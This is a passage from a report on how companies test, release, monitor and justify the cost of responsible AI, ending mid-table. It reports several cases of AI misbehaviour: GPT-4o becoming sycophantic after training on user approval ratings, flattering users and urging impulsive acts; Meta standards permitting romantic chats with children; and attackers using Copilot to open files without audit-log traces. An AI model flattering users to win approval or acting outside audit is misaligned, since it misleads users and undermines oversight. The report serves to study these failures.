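| Decision | When it makes sense | Example for the health chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Release | The product meets every criterion | It passes for all intended users |
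| Limited release | It meets the criteria only for some users or uses | It passes in English but not in Spanish, so the company launches it in English only |
| Redesign | The team can remove the cause | It orders wrong repeat prescriptions, so the team takes away its access to the pharmacy |
| Abandonment | No version that serves the purpose would pass | It can't safely decide which patients a hospital sees first, and that was its only purpose |

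### Who signs and who can block

Under Microsoft's framework, staff recommend a release by arguing that the safeguards have lowered the risk to medium or low, that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that the model can be released securely. The executives responsible for AI governance "or their delegates" make the final decision. An outsider would want to know how often a delegate decides, and whether that person is also responsible for meeting the product's launch date.

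The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), part of the settlement that let OpenAI restructure, confirms that the Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit parent's board can halt a release even if the model meets the company's risk thresholds. This power is valuable because thresholds cover only the risks that somebody thought of. In safety decisions, directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can't sit on the for-profit company's board.

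The committee is less independent than this suggests. O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, notes that three of its four members also sit on OpenAI's board. *Not For Private Gain* found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff. Without staff, its part-time members would depend on the company to tell them what needs blocking.

Sometimes a company releases a product despite a known risk. Under Microsoft's rules for using other companies' AI applications, teams must document the remaining risk and their reason for going ahead. If the product missed a criterion, the record should also give the result, the name of the person who accepted it and the date the exception expires. Without an expiry date, the team working on the next version may treat the exception as the standard.

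### Whether reviews change anything

Microsoft reports how many reviews it carried out, but its account of the release process doesn't include how many products reviewers refused, delayed or changed. The company accepts in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) that a rising number of sensitive-use cases, 396 in 2024, isn't in itself a sign of success. Its case studies describe safeguards that teams added, but the company chose which cases to publish.

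In 2025, Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether the OpenAI committee had ever halted or altered a release, citing confidentiality. He said more as a witness in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Not For Private Gain quotes him as testifying that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for information had delayed models many other times. He also testified that nobody had resisted. This is good evidence that the committee has used its power, but the public still doesn't know which models it delayed or what OpenAI changed as a result.

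A published count of refusals would also need some explanation. If Microsoft had refused none of its 450 sensitive-use cases, reviewers might be unwilling to refuse anything, or teams might drop their worst ideas before submitting them. A count of the products that changed because of a review, with a sentence about each change, would help show which explanation is right.

### The GPT-4o update: a fault the procedure missed

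On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The update had gone through OpenAI's usual checks, which *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes. The model generally did well on standard tests of its abilities and behaviour. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, while OpenAI used its tests for deception and false statements mainly to track progress. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version.

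Some of the expert testers who talk to each new model before launch were concerned about this one's tone and style, and some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. The release process had no specific test for it either. OpenAI's published principles for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, and its staff had been discussing the risk for some time, but the company had never turned this ethical requirement into a release criterion.

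OpenAI had good figures for the model, but a few experts were uneasy about it. The company launched it because users in the trial had responded well, a decision it now describes as "the wrong call".

The trial was weak evidence because OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals and also used such ratings to judge its trials. A model trained to win approval will tend to do well on a test that measures approval. In OpenAI's early assessment, the new signal helped weaken the one that had been limiting sycophancy. Several changes that had looked beneficial separately may have caused the problem when combined.

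By Sunday, two days after the full release, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, the company tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised several changes:

- It would treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and user trials looked good.
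- It would add tests for sycophancy to the release process and improve its other tests and trials.
- It would sometimes let volunteers try a model and comment on it before launch.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. It hadn't announced this one because it expected users to notice little difference.

The promise to act on testers' impressions will be the hardest to keep, because someone will have doubts about almost any release. A company can make the promise easier to keep by requiring whoever approves the release to answer each doubt in writing.

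### The Meta guidelines: a fault the procedure approved

In August 2025 Reuters revealed an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*. Staff and contractors used it to decide what behaviour was acceptable when they built and trained the company's chatbots. According to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, which carries the Reuters story, the standards permitted "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. They prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable, so someone had considered where the limit should be.

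The document recorded approval by Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist. Meta confirmed that it was genuine and removed the passages on flirting and romantic role-play with children after Reuters asked about them. A spokesman, Andy Stone, said the passages were wrong and contradicted company policy, and acknowledged that enforcement had been inconsistent. Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters asked about, and it declined to provide the updated document. According to The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens* (2025), the company later blocked its chatbots from discussing romance and self-harm with teenagers.

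Some Meta staff had objected to a related decision, according to internal documents that a New Mexico court made public in January 2026. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex talking chatbots for minors* reports that Mark Zuckerberg approved minors' access to chatbot companions, although safety staff had warned that the chatbots were capable of sexual interactions. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* quotes an employee who wrote that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls" and that the AI group's leaders had refused, citing Zuckerberg's decision. The article also says that he opposed "explicit" conversations with minors. The documents come from the state's attorney general, who is suing Meta. The company accuses him of choosing them selectively.

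OpenAI's procedure failed to detect a fault, while Meta's allowed one, so the companies needed different remedies. A test for sycophancy would probably have helped OpenAI. More testing against Meta's standards would not have helped, because a tester who followed them would have marked a romantic reply to a child as acceptable. Meta needed someone outside the approval process, such as a child-protection specialist, to review the standards. Staff who objected also needed access to someone who could block a launch.

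Sign-off from several departments was no protection. People can approve a 200-page document without reading every example in it, and each department can assume that another has checked the difficult parts.

### Releasing in stages

A staged release makes a product available to larger and larger groups of users, so that faults appear while few people are exposed. Suppose the health chatbot has a million conversations a month and gives a dangerous answer in one out of 10,000. An immediate full release would produce about 100 dangerous answers in the first month. A first stage of 30,000 conversations would produce about three, with a 95% chance of at least one. To notice them, the company must check samples of conversations instead of waiting for complaints.

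Microsoft released Copilot Cowork, its agent for office work, to an early-access programme in late March 2026 and to customers generally in June. In May, it opened Copilot Health to selected US adults, the population it had studied in its user research. Starting with this group is sensible, but Microsoft can't learn much from this first stage about how teenagers or people in other countries would use the product.

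A more detailed example is Smart Impression, a Microsoft tool that drafts the summary of a radiologist's report. More than 100 radiologists used it on 40,000 reports in a private trial. By the end of a later public trial, radiologists were accepting half of its drafts unchanged and almost three-quarters with at most minor edits. Microsoft also had practising radiologists evaluate the drafts in each release cycle. These evaluations are better evidence of accuracy than the acceptance rates, which Microsoft treats as a sign of quality, because a tired radiologist can accept a wrong draft.

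Each stage needs its own criteria for moving on and stopping. OpenAI's small user trial of GPT-4o gave the company an early chance to catch the fault, but it measured whether users liked the model, not what the model encouraged them to do. Short stages will also miss harm that builds up slowly, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

### Telling users and customers what to expect

A company should tell customers what its tests found, because customers may use the product in ways the company never tested. A model card describes a model, and an application card describes a product built on it. Between January 2026 and its latest annual report, Microsoft published 20 cards for applications and platforms, covering their capabilities, limitations, safety features and intended uses. For its most capable models, the Microsoft framework also calls for a summary of test results and any remaining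 risks that depend on the setting, such as bias.

A hospital that wants to use the health chatbot to decide who sees a doctor first should learn from the chatbot's card that the team tested it only on adults with general questions. A warning that "the system may make mistakes" would be accurate but wouldn't help the hospital decide whether to use it. The company also has to revise the card when the product changes. Microsoft, for example, updated its documentation for the Azure OpenAI service in May 2024 when it added GPT-4o.

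Patients are unlikely to read a card. Microsoft has found it especially important to put notices inside its Copilot products because Copilot users are less likely to look for documentation. Anything a patient must know to use the chatbot safely, such as the fact that it can't see their prescriptions, should therefore appear on the screen where they type.

### Responding to incidents

Microsoft formalised its response to AI incidents in 2025 with playbooks on 13 topics. These are written plans for what security, product and legal staff should do in an incident, and Microsoft's teams practise them in drills. For the health chatbot, a playbook on dangerous advice should name someone who can switch off answers about doses at any hour without asking permission. It should also explain how to find and warn people who have already received bad advice.

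A company has to hear about a problem before it can fix it. Microsoft's Security Response Center received more than 11,000 submissions in 2025, and over 600 of them became full AI safety or security cases. Microsoft classed 13% of cases as "AI-derived harm", or about 80 if the percentage refers to those 600. These figures depend heavily on who reports. Security researchers know where to send a software flaw, but a patient who took too much medicine is more likely to call a doctor than the company that made the AI product.

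This may help to explain Microsoft's surprising statement in its 2025 report that all of its incident-level events in 2024 involved people trying to misuse its products or get around their security, and that none came from a malfunction or ordinary use. The sycophantic GPT-4o did not harm any computer system or involve an attacker. To learn about such faults, a company needs a simple way for users to complain within the product, and staff who look for patterns in the complaints.

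Investigators also need records from before the incident. Outside researchers found that attackers could use Copilot to open files without leaving a trace in the usual audit log. A separate Microsoft logging system recorded this activity, so the company could search more than 90 million records for affected customers. It found no evidence of harm and repaired the audit log. Without the second system, Microsoft would have had no way to tell whether attackers had exploited the flaw.

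The quickest remedy is often a rollback, which means restoring an earlier version. A company can do this only if it has kept that version and can still run it safely. Rolling back an agent doesn't undo what it has already done. If the health agent has ordered the wrong medicine for 40 patients, the company can restore last week's version in an hour, but someone still has to call the pharmacies to correct the orders.

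### From incidents to new tests

After each incident, Microsoft holds a review and sorts the repairs by severity. A dedicated team tracks the short- and medium-term repairs until they are complete, while longer-term ones go into the normal engineering work. If Microsoft confirms a fault in one AI service, it opens cases for other services that use similar models. This can prevent a second incident, because products built on the same model may share its weaknesses.

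The team should then turn the fault into a permanent test. Suppose the health chatbot told a man to rest after he wrote that it felt as if an elephant were sitting on his chest. The team could write 300 other indirect descriptions of a heart attack and first run them on the faulty version. If that version passes, the new test doesn't detect the fault and the team has to rewrite it. Once the repaired version passes, the team should run the test before every later release, since a change made for another reason could bring the fault back. Microsoft's RAMPART tool similarly turns red-team findings into repeatable tests, according to the company's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026).

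Microsoft describes these practices as part of a wider move from single reviews before release to continuous oversight. The main reason is that an agent's behaviour can change as it builds up memories or gains access to new tools, even without a new release. Microsoft now offers controls that limit which tools an agent may use, record its actions and let an administrator block it. It also plans to check its most advanced models for signs of new dangerous capabilities at least every six months.

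A company can easily promise to monitor a product after release and then neglect to do it. On the Microsoft podcast *AI Testing and Evaluation*, Amanda Craig Deckard of the company's Office of Responsible AI describes what Microsoft learned from the drug industry (Sullivan and Craig Deckard). Even when drug makers must keep studying a medicine after approval, the studies don't always happen, partly because companies care most about the tests that get them onto the market and partly because regulators have limited resources. An AI company has the same incentive to focus on tests before release. It can counter that incentive by deciding before launch which monitoring results would make it withdraw the product and who must act on them.

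### Records an outsider should ask for

After the Meta story, the US senator Josh Hawley, in *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* (2025), demanded every draft and version of the standards, a list of the products they governed, and the company's enforcement playbooks and known exceptions. He also wanted to learn who had approved the standards and how long they had been in effect. An auditor, a large customer or a regulator can adapt his requests to check whether a company carried out its procedure:

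- **Criteria:** every version of the requirements and release criteria, with dates that show whether the company wrote them before it saw the results.
- **Results:** all test attempts, including failures, with sample sizes and testers' written doubts.
- **Decisions:** who signed, who could have blocked the release, and every exception with its reason and expiry date.
- **Effects of review:** how many products reviewers refused, delayed or changed, and what changed.
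- **Monitoring:** the conditions for withdrawing the product, the incident log, the time each response took, and the tests the company added afterwards.

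## How companies justify the cost

Testers, outside experts and staff who can respond to incidents at night all cost money, and a product earns nothing while it waits for another round of tests. The usual argument to the people who control the budget is that ethics by design, which companies mostly call responsible AI, pays for itself.

### The commercial case

Companies usually start by appealing to trust. In Microsoft's 2026 report, Natasha Crampton, the company's chief responsible AI officer, writes that "trust is essential to unlocking AI's benefits", and that Microsoft wants customers to use AI with "justified confidence". Business customers may also want proof. Deng and colleagues report that leading firms have started to include responsible AI criteria in their procurement, so a supplier without test results may lose the sale.

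The other arguments for the spending are mostly about avoiding losses. *How can responsible AI bridge the gap between investment and impact?*, from the consulting firm EY, argues that good governance prevents costly technical and ethical breaches. It adds that a public commitment to responsible AI may reassure anxious employees, and that governance can reduce the cost of recruiting and keeping staff. Supporters also expect fewer lawsuits and fewer changes to make when new regulation arrives.

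Large companies worry about some of these losses. According to Mondaq's *What Corporate America Fears About AI*, 38% of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, tell investors that AI could damage their reputation. This is the AI risk they cite most often. However, these disclosures aren't evidence that testing would prevent the damage.

### Surveys that link responsible AI to returns

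In mid-2025, EY (2025) surveyed 975 senior executives in 21 countries, all with some responsibility for AI at companies with over $1 billion in annual revenue. The survey asked which responsible AI measures their companies had adopted and whether AI had improved business results. Executives whose companies monitored AI in real time were 34% more likely to report better revenue growth and 65% more likely to report cost savings.

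These are relative figures. Overall, 54% of respondents reported better revenue growth. If half the companies had real-time monitoring, a 34% difference would mean that about 62% of companies with monitoring reported better growth, compared with 46% of those without it.

Monitoring may not have caused that gap, because a company that relies heavily on AI has both more reason to monitor it and more opportunity to profit from it. In Grant Thornton's *The AI proof gap* (2026), a survey of 950 business leaders, 58% of organisations with fully integrated AI reported revenue growth from it, compared with 15% of those still running pilots, which makes this explanation plausible. Causation could also run the other way, since a company whose AI already makes money can afford to monitor it.

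The executives were also judging work for which they were partly responsible. Someone who is proud of a company's AI programme will probably rate both its controls and its results highly. Their judgement of controls in particular may be unreliable. When EY asked them to match controls to five AI risks, only 12% got all five right, and chief risk officers did slightly worse than average.

EY's figures on losses are also hard to interpret. Almost all respondents (99%) reported financial losses from AI risks, averaging about $4.4 million. Companies that had lost more than $10 million had an average of 4.5 of ten suitable controls, compared with 6.4 for those that had lost $1 million or less. Missing controls may well have led to the larger losses, but the difference may also reflect what executives have noticed. An executive who has just been through an expensive failure knows which controls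 were missing, while one who hasn't may assume that everything works.

PwC (2025), another consulting firm, surveyed 310 US business leaders at director level or above in the autumn of 2025. It asked what they thought were the biggest benefits organisations "can gain" from responsible AI and AI governance, and let them select as many as they liked. PwC reports that 58% say responsible AI improves return on investment and efficiency, but respondents could honestly have selected that answer even if their own company had earned nothing from responsible AI.

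A separate PwC survey of chief executives, which ITPro covered, found that companies with strong "AI foundations" were three times more likely to report meaningful financial returns. Those foundations include responsible AI frameworks but also technology for using AI across the whole company, and the technology alone might explain the result.

EY, PwC and Grant Thornton sell advice on governing AI, so they have little reason to publish a survey showing that governance wastes money. A more convincing study would introduce monitoring in randomly chosen business units first and the others later, and measure the results from company accounts.

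### Losses and share prices

Loss records and share prices are stronger evidence because they don't depend on an executive's opinion. *AI and Operational Losses* (McLemore and Mihov, 2025) uses confidential reports to the Federal Reserve from 36 banking groups that hold about 82% of US banking assets. The reports cover losses from causes such as fraud, system failures and unfulfilled obligations to clients. A one-standard-deviation increase in AI investment, measured by the share of employees with AI skills, was associated with 24% higher losses, or about $12 million a quarter for the median group.

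To test whether the investment caused the losses, McLemore and Mihov used the fact that some groups had long hired from universities strong in AI research, so they could recruit AI specialists more easily when demand rose. Losses were also higher where this advantage predicted more investment.

The additional losses associated with AI investment were larger at banks with weaker risk management. This fits the business case that good controls prevent costly failures. However, well-managed banks differ from others in many ways, and their risk management covers far more than testing AI before release.

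Researchers use event studies to estimate how an incident affects a company's share price. They predict how the price would have moved without the incident, usually from the movement of the wider market, and subtract this from the actual change. *Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) applied the method to 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that the failures reduced the companies' value. Small companies lost more than large ones. Accuracy failures had the largest effect, followed by safety, privacy and fairness failures, so a company that cared only about its share price would have the least reason to test for bias.

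*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports an average abnormal loss of 21.04%, but that average comes from only five US firms, too few to take it at face value. One firm losing 80% and four losing 6.3% each would give the same average.

Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) also describes a technical problem with event studies of AI. News about one company's AI can move a whole industry, so if researchers use an industry index to predict the share's normal movement, the index may already include the reaction they are trying to measure. Statistical biases can also distort the results. In research on cyberattacks, average losses looked highly significant until researchers corrected for several biases.

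Ceccarelli and Wang (2026), in *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, studied how investors priced the risk before any incident. They compared the returns of US companies with high and low ESG scores, which rate how companies handle environmental, social and governance issues, in the two weeks after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They left out technology firms and controlled for how much each company stood to gain from AI. Companies with low scores returned 4 percentage points less than those with high scores. Privacy and data security scores had the strongest link to returns.

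Analysts didn't change their earnings forecasts differently for the two groups. Ceccarelli and Wang conclude that investors wanted a higher return for holding companies that might suffer an AI disaster, which makes it more expensive for those companies to raise money. Among companies with high exposure to AI, a portfolio that bought low scorers and bet against high scorers gained about 55% over 2023 and 2024, which fits this explanation but weakens the business case. An ESG score also doesn't show whether a company tests its products, since a company can protect its customer database well without ever having tested a chatbot.

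Investors also seem to respond to harm partly according to what it will cost them. Muktadir-Al-Mukit (2026) examined 44,859 news items about all kinds of corporate misconduct and found stronger reactions when the news was financially material to the company. Event studies can show only that incidents are expensive, while the business case also depends on whether testing prevents enough incidents to cover its cost.

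### When testing doesn't pay

Suppose the company with the health chatbot has a 10% chance of a serious incident that would cost it $30 million in refunds, repairs and lost customers. Testing costs $2 million and halves the chance to 5%. The expected saving is 5% of $30 million, or $1.5 million, which is $500,000 less than the testing costs.

Now suppose the same incident would also do $100 million of harm to patients and other outsiders. The expected saving to everyone is 5% of $130 million, or $6.5 million. Testing is clearly worthwhile for society, but whether it is worthwhile for the company depends on how much of the outsiders' harm the company has to pay for.

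| Share of outsiders' harm the company pays | Cost of an incident to the company | Expected saving from testing | Saving minus the $2 million cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $30 million | $1.5 million | –$0.5 million |
| 10% | $40 million | $2 million | $0 |
| 50% | $80 million | $4 million | $2 million |
| 100% | $130 million | $6.5 million | $4.5 million |

In this example, the company would break even on testing if it had to pay for 10% of the harm. If testing also delayed the launch and cost $1 million in sales, that share would rise to 30%.

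People can also easily get the answer they want from this kind of calculation. If the chance of an incident were 14% instead of 10%, halving it would save the company $2.1 million, and testing would pay for itself even if the company faced no liability. Nobody can tell 10% from 14% for a new product, so a safety team can choose the higher figure and a manager with a launch date the lower one, and neither will be obviously wrong. The assumption that testing halves the risk is just as uncertain.

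### How outsiders' harm becomes the company's cost

Legal liability is the most direct way. If patients who received dangerous advice can sue, and a tenth of the total harm is paid as compensation, the company in the example breaks even. Large settlements and fines can also affect what a company does next. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) note in *Whose Risks Count?* that Meta agreed to pay $650 million to settle a privacy case in Illinois, and switched off face recognition on Facebook in November 2021, eight months after the court approved the settlement.

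Liability works badly when victims don't know what happened to them. A patient who took the wrong dose may still have the conversation with the chatbot, but a job applicant rejected by biased screening software usually doesn't know that software made the decision. US law also largely shields platforms from liability for what other people post, so victims of a deepfake scam advertisement on Facebook may have little chance of recovering their money from Meta.

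A company also can't pay more than it has. A start-up with $20 million can lose at most $20 million in a lawsuit, whatever the court awards, so halving a 10% risk of that loss saves it at most $1 million on average. The threat of a huge lawsuit therefore doesn't justify spending $2 million on testing.

Insurance can help because the insurer can pay victims when the company can't, but it can also remove the company's incentive to test. Suppose the company is liable for half the outsiders' harm, or $50 million, and insures against those claims. Testing cuts the insurer's expected payout from $5 million to $2.5 million. If the insurer lowers the premium by the same amount, the company saves $4 million in total, which is more than testing costs. If the insurer charges every company the same premium, the company saves only $1.5 million, which is less than testing costs, even though the victims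 will still be paid.

An insurer therefore has to check a product's test results or leave part of the loss with the company. Testing would again save the company money if its deductible, the amount it pays before the insurance does, were above $10 million. Setting a fair discount for testing is also difficult for an insurer, because it needs to know how much testing lowers the risk.

Contracts with customers can make testing pay off sooner and with more certainty. A hospital that buys the chatbot can require the company to cover its losses if the advice is wrong, or refuse to sign until it has seen the test results. If the company needs those results to win a contract worth $1 million in profit, testing brings in $2.5 million and costs $2 million. The company gets the contract profit whether or not an incident ever happens, so that profit is easier to defend in a budget meeting than a small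 reduction in a small risk.

But customers negotiate to protect their own interests. A hospital will worry about lawsuits from its patients, so its interests overlap with theirs. An employer that buys a hiring screener may care much less about the qualified applicants the screener rejects.

### Which harms companies report to investors

Allmendinger and colleagues examined how often harm to other people becomes a risk that a company discloses to its investors. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must disclose in their filings any risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, so a type of harm that could become expensive for the company should appear there. The researchers used language models to classify AI incidents and disclosed risks by type, checked samples by hand, and matched 1,901 incidents to filings from before and after each one.

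In half of the cases, the company did not disclose that type of risk before the incident or in its next filing. Filings covered the risk type for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security weaknesses, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation and concentration of power.

In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. The filings of Google's parent company, Alphabet, covered the type of risk in the chatbot case but not in the Turkish one. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that filings leave out harms to society because these harms rarely give any one person a claim against the company.

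Filings don't record costs, so a risk missing from them may have cost the company nothing, or it may have cost something the company didn't disclose. Amazon and Apple rarely disclosed even the risk of system failures, possibly because a single incident is trivial to companies that large. Disclosure has generally increased, and the share of incidents with an undisclosed risk type fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But for harms to society, the share has been 96% since the start of 2024. A company that chose its tests by financial risk alone would have little reason to test for these harms.

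### What practitioners say

Deng and colleagues found four main arguments that practitioners think can win support for this work from their teams or managers:

- The work can take less effort, for example with tools that fit how engineers already work.
- It protects long-term profit and the company's reputation.
- Customers or users are asking for it.
- Current or expected regulation requires it.

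The first argument gets less public attention than the others, but it may be the easiest to act on. In the invented example, a tool that cut the cost of testing from $2 million to $1.4 million would make testing worth its cost without a change in the law. Customer demand is most persuasive when it is specific. In two of the studies, work on explaining AI decisions gained support inside companies once colleagues saw that customers wanted it.

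These arguments often fail. More than 120 of the 161 papers describe responsible AI work as a lower priority than other AI development. Many of the people interviewed do this work themselves, so they may be inclined to see it as underfunded. But the papers also report that managers assign engineers to the main product first, which leaves few for fairness testing, and that designers, user researchers and policy staff are scarce and often have insecure jobs.

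Product teams set the schedule, and some practitioners had time only for superficial bias checks before a deadline. Those who argue for work that would cost money or delay a launch often meet resistance from their leaders. Some burn out because they take on work outside their formal role, and others see colleagues choose projects with better resources. Despite the new responsible AI jobs, studies from 2024 and 2025 still find that this work has far fewer staff than the main development work.

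Start-ups have fewer resources for testing than larger companies and a weaker financial motive to do it. Their staff may know that they should test a model for bias, but the company is trying to survive and has no dedicated team for the work. As the $20 million example shows, start-ups also have less money at stake in a lawsuit.

Many practitioners distrust the profit argument even when it works. They told researchers that it tends to produce superficial compliance, and several studies in the review support them. Metcalf and colleagues in 2019 and Mittal and colleagues in 2024 described organisations that adopted fairness or transparency tools mainly for public relations and did not address the underlying harm. Hadley and colleagues found companies that followed ethical practices only when it suited their business. This pattern would make sense if the benefit comes from reputation, because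 customers can see a company's published principles but not the tests it skipped.

Business scholars reply that a company can't fully separate its commercial interests from society's. Zimmer and colleagues argued in 2022 that the long-term financial value of responsible AI should be a core part of company strategy. A good practical reason to agree is that work driven by conviction depends on particular people, and many of the people described in the review are exhausted or have moved to other projects. If a large customer's contract requires a test, the company will still run it after the employee who first argued for it has left.

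The reply is convincing for harms, such as a wrong dose, that customers, courts or insurers can turn into a cost for the company. It is much weaker in cases like the rejected job applicant or the Turkish news outlets, where a company can skip the test and lose nothing. In two of the reviewed papers, Ryan et al. and Wang et al. suggest giving practitioners a way to raise concerns outside the company when internal channels fail. Researchers have yet to work out how charities, journalists or other outsiders could support these practitioners.

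## Do the procedures improve products? Experiments and audits

A company that pays for testing assumes that the tests will make its product better. In the invented budget for the health chatbot, testing halved the chance of a serious incident, but a real company would have trouble finding evidence for a figure like that. The evidence that exists can be arranged as a ladder, from the easiest claim to prove to the hardest:

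1. The team carried out the procedure.
2. The procedure found faults.
3. The product's behaviour improved.
4. Fewer people came to harm.

A team can complete a review but miss an important fault, or find the fault and release the product anyway. Microsoft's count of its reviews, for example, is evidence only that the reviews took place. To find out whether such work uncovers faults and leads to better products, researchers have run a few experiments on engineers and audited products already on sale.

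### Telling engineers to be ethical

The cheapest measure is to give engineers a code of ethics. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers how they would respond to 11 short scenarios. They told some participants to consider the code of the ACM, a large professional society for computer scientists, and compared the two groups' answers.

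The code had no observed effect, but the study could have missed a small one. If the 168 participants formed two equal groups, the study could reliably detect only a difference of at least about 22 percentage points on a single yes-or-no scenario, although combining the 11 scenarios could reveal a smaller one. Despite the result, Murphy-Hill, quoted by his university, NC State (2018), thought it admirable for the society to keep its code up to date.

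Participants who had heard a news story about a particular unethical practice were less likely to say they would engage in it, according to It Will Never Work in Theory (2022), a site that summarises software research. The sample was very small, and nobody had assigned people to read the stories, so developers who follow such news may already care more about ethics.

Appeals to personal responsibility look more promising, at least for changing stated intentions. Román Almánzar, Grüning and Edinger-Schons (2024), in *'It wasn't me'*, randomly assigned 263 American programmers to read either that people control technology or that it develops regardless of what they do. Those who read the first message expressed a stronger intention to correct bias in AI. The effect was largest among programmers who were most comfortable with inequality between social groups, while the more egalitarian programmers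 had strong intentions whichever message they read.

The experiment measured what programmers said they intended to do, not whether they later changed any code. A programmer who has just read about responsibility can easily guess which answer sounds responsible.

### Noticing a problem

Two experiments tested tools meant to help engineers notice more problems. In *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd (2020) studied datasheets, documents that describe a dataset's origin, contents and suitable uses. She asked 23 machine learning engineers to plan a face recognition system for a chain of jewellery shops that wanted to identify repeat offenders and, eventually, suspicious behaviour.

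All the engineers received the same 171 photographs. Boyd had deliberately chosen an unbalanced set: about 71% showed men and 89% showed white people. She also gave a datasheet to 11 engineers chosen at random, and asked everyone to think aloud for about 25 minutes. She waited until afterwards to ask whether they had noticed any ethical or legal issues.

Seven of the 11 engineers with a datasheet raised an ethical issue without prompting, compared with four of the 12 without one. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a gap at least this large in favour of datasheets would occur by chance about 15% of the time if they made no difference. The datasheet stated that the data was mostly white and male, so some of the benefit came from its author having already spotted the problem. Someone writing a datasheet in a company might overlook it.

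By the end of the interviews, 22 of the 23 engineers had named an ethical issue, including everyone without a datasheet. Many of them evidently knew about such problems but didn't think to raise them during a technical task. Asking "who could this hurt?" at a design meeting may therefore achieve much of what a longer document would. Boyd suggests asking such questions at irregular intervals, because people may get used to answering no on a standard form.

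Another experiment, *Farsight* (2024), tested a tool for people who build features with a language model. While they write instructions for the model, the tool shows them news about related AI incidents. It also uses a language model to suggest how people might use the feature, whom it could affect and how it could harm them. The 42 participants were Google employees, half of them software engineers.

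Each participant first had up to ten minutes to list the possible harms of an email summariser without help. They then examined a program that detects toxic text, using the full tool, a simpler version called Farsight Lite, or a guide that combined Microsoft's harm-modelling exercise with a published list of harms. Finally, they listed the harms of an article summariser, again without help. Fourteen people used each aid.

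| Aid | Average change in the number of harms people listed without help |
|---|---|
| Farsight | +2.42 |
| Farsight Lite | +3.00 |
| Standard guide | −0.14 |

The tool also changed how people approached the task. At first, most participants began by considering technical failures, such as an inaccurate summary. Afterwards, more began with the people who might use the feature. One participant described moving from "protecting the AI company" to thinking about end users. Several said they had never before tried to anticipate an AI feature's harms.

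A longer list of harms isn't necessarily better. None of the aids significantly changed the average likelihood or severity of the harms listed, but these ratings were too unreliable to show whether the lists had improved. The seven raters, four of whom co-wrote the paper, barely agreed with one another. Their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. When a participant suggested that a wrong summary could damage a journalist's reputation, three raters scored the likelihood of that harm as 1, 3 and 4 out of 4.

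Participants also did the final task right after using the tool, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effect would last until their next project. Three people listed fewer harms after using the guide, perhaps because it had tired them. If so, the guide would work better for a team that could spread the work over several days than it did in this experiment.

### From noticing to fixing

Noticing more harms can be discouraging if people don't know what to do about them. Farsight offered no remedies, and some participants felt anxious or overwhelmed. One warned that people have a limited "empathy quota", so a long list of harms could distract them from more useful work. Others thought of remedies, such as letting people appeal if the program removed their posts, and one questioned whether the feature was worth developing. But nobody had to build a safer version, so the experiment doesn't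 show whether participants would have used these ideas to change the product.

The engineers in Boyd's study often disagreed about the remedy even when they had noticed the same problem. Some wanted the photographs to reflect the shops' customers, some wanted them to reflect the population of the United States, and others wanted equal numbers from each group. Two considered darkening photographs of light-skinned people, but while one planned to automate this, the other dropped the idea after remembering that faces differ in more than skin colour. Four engineers, all with datasheets, considered replacing the dataset, which is a more promising solution. One engineer without a datasheet considered stopping the project.

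The engineer who planned to darken photographs had noticed a real bias, but the resulting system could still have performed badly on Black customers. A company that counts the problems its staff raise would record this as a success. It would have to test the finished system on a representative set of faces to find out whether the remedy had worked.

### The Cowgill experiment

Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, went further by testing what engineers built. They had about 400 engineers each write a program that predicts people's mathematical skill from the kind of biographical information found on a job application. Each program made predictions for 20,000 people who weren't in its training data, for a total of 8.2 million predictions. These people had taken a standard test for an international survey of adult skills, so the researchers could compare the predictions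 with real scores.

About 80% of the participants were students in a university machine learning course, where the task was a graded assignment. Another 60 were freelancers with almost four years' experience on average. The students had less experience, but 31% of them had worked as software engineers at a well-known company.

In the study's public registration, Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) explain that the unrepresentative version of the data contained people who fitted social stereotypes about who is good at mathematics, so it was biased against women. Something similar can happen when a company trains a program on whatever records are easiest to get. The researchers randomly assigned each engineer to one of four conditions.

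| What the engineers received | Result |
|---|---|
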